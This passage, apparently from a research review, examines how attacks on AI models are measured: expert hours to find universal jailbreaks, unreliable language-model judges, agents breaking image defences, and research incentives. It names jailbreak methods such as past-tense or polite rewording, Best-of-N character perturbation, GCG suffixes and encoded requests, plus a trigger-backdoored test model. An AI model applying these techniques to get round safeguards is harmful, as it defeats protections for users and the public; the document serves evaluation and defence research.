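Measuring only the computation an attack uses makes strong attacks look easy, because it leaves out the time an expert spends studying the defence, as in the 2020 re-test of image defences. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 57% of the security papers they surveyed tried to measure the resources an attack or defence needs, but that many overlooked human effort. They suggest estimating how long the attack's code took to write, for example from the dates of changes in its software repository, though they call this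 imperfect.

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are unreliable too. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper in which a white-box attacker knows the training data and another in which he doesn't. A third paper describes almost the same attacker as the second but calls him "gray-box". Black-box attackers vary as much, with no similar model to practise on in one paper and several in another. Many papers also describe what the attacker knows about the model but omit the rest of the system, such as the software that resizes a picture before the model receives it. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop these labels and state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of each component.

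Even a careful statement of this kind would not distinguish the four teams in the contest, because all of them knew equally little about the detectors. They probably differed in how well they understood web pages. Apruzzese and colleagues considered treating different levels of this expertise as different threat models, but decided against it because nobody can measure the expertise and a defender should assume the attacker is an expert anyway. This is sensible advice for a defender, but the simple-first view depends on the difference between an expert and an amateur, so its supporters need another way to measure it.

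### Expert hours against chat models

Working time comes closest to measuring how difficult an attack is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives times for two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Xander Davies of AISI gave further figures that month in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*.

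| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

According to Davies, models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a test that recorded only whether an attack existed would have given them all the same result. Measuring the hours needed to find one showed that some companies had made progress, and where. The figures cover systems released up to October 2025, and the safeguards on later models may take longer to break.

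The 40-fold difference, however, is between reusing an attack and discovering one. The expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that somebody else had already published, but needed 7 hours for the second because they had to invent one. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. But anyone who waits for a jailbreak to be published, including a novice, may need only minutes to use it, unless the company has fixed the weakness.

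The times also don't show how much harm an attack could do. AISI measured whether the model complied with forbidden requests, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

The last row of the table is the most useful for deciding which work should come first. A company can spend a great deal on stopping experts from getting help with biological weapons and still protect against other harmful requests with safeguards that anyone can bypass in 10 minutes. AISI says that some systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Image classifiers became somewhat more robust to noise and blur as they improved in general, but developers of chat models can't count on general improvements to make their models more resistant to jailbreaks.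 AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

### When the count of successes is wrong

Every measure of difficulty relies on a judgment of whether an attack has succeeded. For chat models, the judge is usually another language model, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests such judges against human readers.

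The researchers tested 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark on four open models, using five attacks. These ranged from asking plainly to GCG, which computes a suffix to add to the request. A judge model, StrongREJECT, first flagged answers as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The raters judged whether the model complied with the request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

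The paper reports that people considered 1,437 of the answers harmful and 5,205 harmless. Its percentages for the two groups are reversed, but the counts fit its description of the ratings, in which higher scores on the 1-to-5 scale were rarer. If the counts are right, only 22% of the answers that the first judge had flagged were harmful.

The researchers then gave four other judges 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. One judge correctly classified 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B had given to plain requests, and 58% of those from a larger model.

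These figures make the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already rated every answer in the test harmful, so easy cases, such as flat refusals, were mostly missing. The test also can't measure how many harmful answers the judges miss, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had rated safe. It is good evidence that judges often mistake harmless answers for harmful ones, but it doesn't establish whether published success rates are too high overall.

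False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. If an attack collects 1,000 answers to a request and counts as successful when the judge flags any of them, the chance of a false success is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%,$$

even if the model never gives a harmful answer. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, works in roughly this way, adding random changes to the characters of a request and making up to 10,000 attempts.

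The researchers correct for the judge's false positives by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of answers flagged as harmful that people also consider harmful. This correction can change how attacks rank.

| Attack | Reported success rate | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many random attempts | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| One careful rewording | 50% | 80% | 40% |

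In one of the researchers' comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have produced a harmful answer than a request with only one. At 22% precision, a single flagged answer is probably a false alarm, but ten flagged answers have about a 92% chance of including at least one harmful answer if the errors are independent. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

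Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong, and when three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too. The tests of literary rewriting and of the Fable models also relied on a panel of judges, so they may have the same problem. But most of the four judges were small models trained only for judging, and a panel of stronger general models may make fewer errors or different ones.

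*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) shows how much a ranking of models can depend on how their answers are judged. Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open models and scored the answers in two ways. A simple rule counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase. A language model, Phi-4, classified each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or a confused reply.

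| Model | Rule | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the most vulnerable model by the rule and the least vulnerable if only fully harmful answers count. Much of the difference arises because the rule's list of refusals used straight apostrophes, so it missed phrases such as "I can't" when the model wrote them with a curly one. At least 49 of the model's 102 apparent failures were refusals of this kind. Without them, its failure rate falls to about 21%, and it moves from most vulnerable to fourth.

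Phi-4's labels may also be wrong. Niloy and Rahaman have not checked them properly against human ratings, and a non-expert's initial check found much less harm. Phi-4 labelled each answer from its first 500 characters only, and it was also one of the seven models ranked. The last column is based on very few answers, since 0.4% is one answer out of 250.

Whether partly harmful answers count as successes also affects how dangerous a simple attack seems. Disguising a request with a code or odd spelling succeeded 62.3% of the time if they count, but 7.1% if they don't. A developer who saw the first figure would treat disguises as urgent, but might work on something else after seeing the second instead.

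### Automated experts

Hours of expert time stop being a good measure of difficulty if a program can do the expert's work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break image defences without human help. They collected 51 defences in the form researchers had published them, often with untidy and poorly documented code, and 24 rewritten as clear exercises for a self-study course. An AI agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it had to alter within the usual limits. It succeeded if the defended model's accuracy fell below half of its normal level.

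The first two rows below come from the version of March 2025, and the others from the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Each attempt to break a defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 51 cents, or about $4 for each published defence it broke. These figures leave out the researchers' work on the agent. General-purpose coding agents had broken none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues wrote a specialised one that followed the steps a human expert would take: get the defence running, make it possible to compute gradients, try a one-step attack, then extend it to many steps.

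Most failures came early in the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 published defences to run in the required form, and it could not get usable gradients from another 9. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. The researchers also could not get most of the candidate defences running after a few hours of work on each. Part of the measured difficulty of an attack therefore comes from bad software, which gives no lasting protection.

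Other failures had more to do with security. When a defence hid its gradients so that following them did not produce a successful attack, the agent did not find a way around this. This kind of problem had needed an expert in the 2020 re-test.

The best score on published defences rose from 21% to 37% between the two versions of the benchmark. Both scores came from models that are old by the standards of late 2026, so 37% is better read as a minimum than as the current limit. More recently, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) reports that an AI coding agent devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

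This weakens the argument that real attackers will keep to simple methods because elaborate ones take too much skill. Part of an elaborate attack is becoming easier, but the argument still has some force. The agents in the benchmark had the defence's full code, which a phisher attacking a commercial detector doesn't have. Sophos's head of AI had also pointed out that computing the change is only part of an attack on a security product. Coding agents may make the rest easier too, but a benchmark of image defences doesn't measure that.

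Cheap automated attacks also help defenders. If an agent can carry out a reasonable attack for a few dollars, a designer has little excuse for publishing a defence without trying one. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works, as long as agents get stuck on problems that people can solve.

### What an attack report should state

The sources above suggest that a report of an attack should include:

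- how many people worked on it, for how many hours, and what experience they had;
- what the attacker knew about each part of the system, what he could change, and whether he received a label, a score or only a delayed reaction;
- the number of queries, including failed attempts, along with the running time and the computing bill;
- whether the success rate is a share of attempts or of targets, and how many tries each target allowed;
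- who or what judged success, and how often people agreed with the judge on answers from the same attack and the same model;
- whether the attack was already public or the attackers had to invent it;
- results for each defence and each kind of request, since an average can hide a 10-minute weakness behind a 5-hour one.

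## What the research community rewards

Recording expert hours or attacking a complete product takes more work than running a standard attack on a standard set of images. Research papers mostly use the standard test. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 on attacks against machine learning or defences against those attacks.

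| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Mainly about attacks | 72% |
| Covers only neural networks | 89% |
| Tests on images | 63% |
| Tests on malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |
| Tests on a real system | 20% |
| Doesn't mention cost | 27% |

Even 20% is a generous count, because it includes papers that attacked popular public models such as the object detector YOLO. None of the real systems worked like Facebook's, where the attacker can't see what the model decided. Nearly 80% of the papers attacked a model on its own, without the software that normally surrounds it, and this share hardly changed over the three years.

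These figures show that the priorities of researchers and companies differed. Someone protecting a phishing detector would have found about four papers on malware, phishing or intrusion, and about 55 on images. But the survey didn't sort attacks into simple and optimised ones, so it can't show how far researchers neglected the simple ones. Some papers did use simple ideas. For example, Nassi and colleagues guessed that self-driving software gives priority to human silhouettes, and made real cars stop for "phantom" figures with no depth. The survey also left out machine learning conferences, where many defences against small changes to images appeared.

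Some of the gaps were closing. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of papers that dealt with images fell from over 75% to 50%, and the share that measured some kind of cost rose from under 30% to over 60%.

The figures are even weaker evidence about motives, because they cover only papers that the conferences accepted. If 72% of the submitted papers were also about attacks, reviewers had no preference. If only half were, reviewers accepted attack papers at about 2.6 times the rate of defence papers. Apruzzese and colleagues write that people typically consider attack papers more novel, but they give no data for this. They also suspect that few researchers test commercial systems because permission is hard to get, which would be an obstacle rather than a preference.

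### How a toy problem became a standard target

Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow himself, write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy studied small $l_p$ changes in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and that the three hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Software can do the scoring because such small changes don't alter the correct label.

The hope mostly failed. The best solutions trained models directly on the quantity the test measures, and they did not seem to work against other kinds of attacker. Adversarial training, for example, barely improved robustness to rotated photographs.

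Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless saw the number of papers as a sign that rules with a clear score make follow-up research easier. A researcher with a new training method can use the same pictures and limit as everyone else and compare one number. A researcher who wants to stop people from posting compromising pictures must first work out which alterations leave the victim recognisable, then convince reviewers that the answer is reasonable. This plausibly explains why so many people chose the toy problem, but nobody in this debate has measured how much the clear score influenced them.

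Croce and colleagues made the comparison easier still by setting up RobustBench, a public ranking that runs the same attacks on every model to identify the most successful ideas. According to its website, they began with $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ limits because researchers had studied these most. The ranking may in turn have made these limits more popular to study.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 defended models in four of the rankings. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The table's last column compares each model's accuracy on clean pictures with that of an undefended network of the same design, or of a related design where Bunzel had no exact match.

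| Pictures and limit | Defended models | Average accuracy, clean | Average accuracy, attacked | Average loss on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $l_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $l_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

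The best model in the first row classifies 75.28% of attacked pictures correctly. Madry's defence got 47% right under the same limit in 2018, although the two figures come from different attacks. Researchers have made progress on the toy problem without solving it. None of the 98 models in that row dates from after 2024, perhaps because researchers have moved on to language models or because new entries have been slow to appear in the ranking.

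Bunzel complains that papers on defended models rarely report what an undefended model would score, so readers can't see how much the defence reduces accuracy. The best model in the first row is 93.6% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended one, so it makes about 13 times as many errors. An attacker who just submits unaltered pictures would succeed much sooner against it than against the undefended one, but ranking models by accuracy under optimised attack gives designers no reason to reduce these errors.

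Researchers use a model's rank on the leaderboard as a credential. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, introduces the models it compares by their ranks, which range from first to forty-third.

Simple failures can also have a clear score. RobustBench's GitHub description lists common corruptions, such as noise and blur, alongside the two $l_p$ limits. A preference for easily scored problems therefore differs from a preference for optimised attacks. It works against problems in which a person has to judge the result, whether the attacker is an expert or an amateur.

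### A wider problem and a harder one

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that limiting the size of an attacker's changes has made the problem contrived, and asks why those changes should have to be invisible. The usual answer, that somebody would notice and report a visible change, doesn't hold when a company checks millions of faces automatically and nobody watches each one.

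Borji would count any altered picture $x'$ that keeps its true label and gets a wrong answer:

$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq g(x),$$

where $g$ gives the true label and $f$ is the model. This covers rotations, blur and shadows as well as computed changes. He also wants to know how accuracy falls as the change grows, instead of reading it off at one small limit. Suppose that one model is 60% accurate at the usual limit and 5% accurate when the changes are clearly visible, while another scores 55% and 40%. A ranking at the usual limit puts the first model on top, although most users would be better off with the second.

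Like those who would fix simple failures first, Borji is concerned with ordinary failures, but he deliberately widens the definition to make the problem harder. He hopes to push researchers towards new kinds of network that rely more on shape than on texture. Under his definition, many changes cannot be scored automatically, because somebody has to supply the true label $g(x')$. He suggests that visible changes may cause more errors than invisible ones, which is likely, but he gives no count and describes the essay as a personal view.

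### Whether research on language models is making progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the move from image classifiers to language models has made matters worse, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An earlier version of the paper was circulating by February 2025.

Jailbreaks are an example of an attack that is hard to define. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, because the right answer changes too. Researchers therefore limited how much an attacker could change the image, so that the right answer stayed the same. A chat model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. But if every prompt that produces harmful text counts as a jailbreak, then so does a prompt that contains the harmful text and asks the model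 to repeat it, which reveals no real weakness.

The search for attacks shows why the problems are harder to solve. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly and follow the gradient, but words don't allow such small changes. The aim is also vague, so algorithms usually optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins with "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues consider such searches close to random guessing and say that people find better attacks, based partly on the 2024 tests in which people outperformed automated attacks against defended models. Automated attacks have improved since then, and AI coding agents can now devise new ones.

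An evaluation can overstate how well a defence works when the defence resembles the test. Suppose attackers obtain 40 harmful answers, and the language model used as a judge flags 25 of them. If the defence filters answers with a similar model, it may block exactly those 25. The evaluation would then count no successful attacks, although 15 harmful answers got through.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that developers have reduced average failures while having "barely improved" security in the worst case. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as progress. The UK AI Security Institute's experts still broke every system they tested, but a later one took them far longer to break than an earlier one. That delay is a substantial gain for a defender who wants attacks to take more effort, but it doesn't help one who needs a guarantee of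 security.

They recommend that researchers say whether a paper is about real security or scientific understanding, and that others judge it accordingly. A paper on real security may show an attack on a vaguely defined problem if the possible harm is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at understanding should study a problem that is formal and measurable, as the $l_p$ problem was. They warn that researchers who can't make progress on such problems have little hope of making progress on vaguer ones.

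### What "simpler" means

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar diagnosis and gives more detailed recommendations. It blames much of the earlier lack of progress on researchers who chased better benchmark numbers without testing their defences rigorously. It calls for separate tests for separate harms, open models that anyone can study, and shared leaderboards.

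One proposed test checks only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which software can detect far more easily than harm in general. Another uses a model trained to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Anyone can verify whether the model revealed the key. The tester also knows that a successful input exists, so if an attack algorithm finds none, the algorithm is at fault. With an ordinary chat model, a search might fail because the attack is weak or because the defence is strong.

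In these proposals, "simpler" describes the problem, whereas the simple-first view is about people who attack with simple methods. The hidden-key test, for example, is simple to score, but finding the trigger may take a very powerful search. Attacks that use simple methods can be very hard to score.

| | Software can score the result | Somebody must judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses simple methods | Randomly rotating a photograph | Rewording a request for dangerous chemistry |
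| Attacker looks for the worst case | Computing a small $l_\infty$ change, or finding the hidden trigger | Searching all possible prompts for a harmful answer |

Schwinn and colleagues want more work in the lower left cell, and Rando and colleagues want the same from papers that aim at understanding. Neither proposal supports studying amateurs before experts. Supporters of the simple-first view can use the argument about measurement only for problems in the upper left cell, such as rotations and noise.

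Schwinn and colleagues discuss a strong objection to their own plan, which is that researchers who had worked only on hidden keys would have missed some simple jailbreaks. People found that they could jailbreak most leading models of the time by putting a harmful request in the past tense or making it polite, and automatic attacks had not revealed this.

Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code or do not belong to an established testing framework. This would make papers easier to compare, but it would also discourage adaptive attacks, because an attack designed for one new defence can't already be part of a standard framework. Such attacks exposed most of the failed image defences, and Schwinn and colleagues still call them crucial, so reviewers would need to make an exception for them.

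### The case for the existing pattern

Goodfellow defends work on small changes as basic research. In a footnote to the 2018 proposal, he notes that this work can reveal shortcomings of neural networks and may later help with the kinds of security that the proposal discusses. Carlini and colleagues' reasons for measuring the worst case include two that apply even without an attacker. On this view, the field shouldn't be judged by how many of its papers study real products. This defence works for papers presented as basic research, but not for the many that were said to make products safer.

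Studying attacks before criminals use them also gives early warning. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They add that solutions need time as well as expert review. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for years before one of them found the flaw. If a flaw in a defence may take that long to find, researchers should start testing the defence before the first attacks. But this argument for starting early applies to all serious weaknesses, including simple ones, so it doesn't show how to divide the work among them.

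The best argument for this pattern is that standard tests limit unsupported claims. According to Schwinn and colleagues, leaderboards excluded defences that were hard to evaluate, such as those that relied on randomness. That rule would have excluded the random resizing that failed its re-test. Every defence also faces the same attacks, so a designer can't earn a place by choosing a weak one. However, some useful protections can't compete. A website that bans users after a few suspicious uploads may stop more attackers than a better classifier would, but a ban can't be entered in a ranking of classifiers.

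### What is known about incentives

Much of what researchers write about incentives is conjecture. Schwinn and colleagues argue that universities are well placed to test AI systems because companies must balance safety against usefulness and start-ups may have defences to sell, while academics face "no such constraints". But academics need publications, and in the same paper Schwinn and colleagues complain of an emphasis on record attack results against commercial models. They support neither point with data on what researchers gain from either kind of work.

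They also predicted that few outsiders would re-test defences for language models, because many researchers would lack the resources or the incentive for such demanding work. Nasr and colleagues' large re-test later that year shows that some researchers still find the work worth doing, though it doesn't refute the prediction.

There are signs that researchers respond to what companies say they need. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies, which worried mainly about poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data. The share of conference papers on poisoning rose in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect a connection, but their only evidence is the timing.

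Contests give more direct evidence, because the organisers state the reward in advance. The 2021 phishing contest broke ties on query counts, which rewarded patience and careful work by hand. Nasr and colleagues' competition also rewarded simple attacks, because its organisers paid for any successful prompt injection. Neither contest shows what reviewers or funders prefer.
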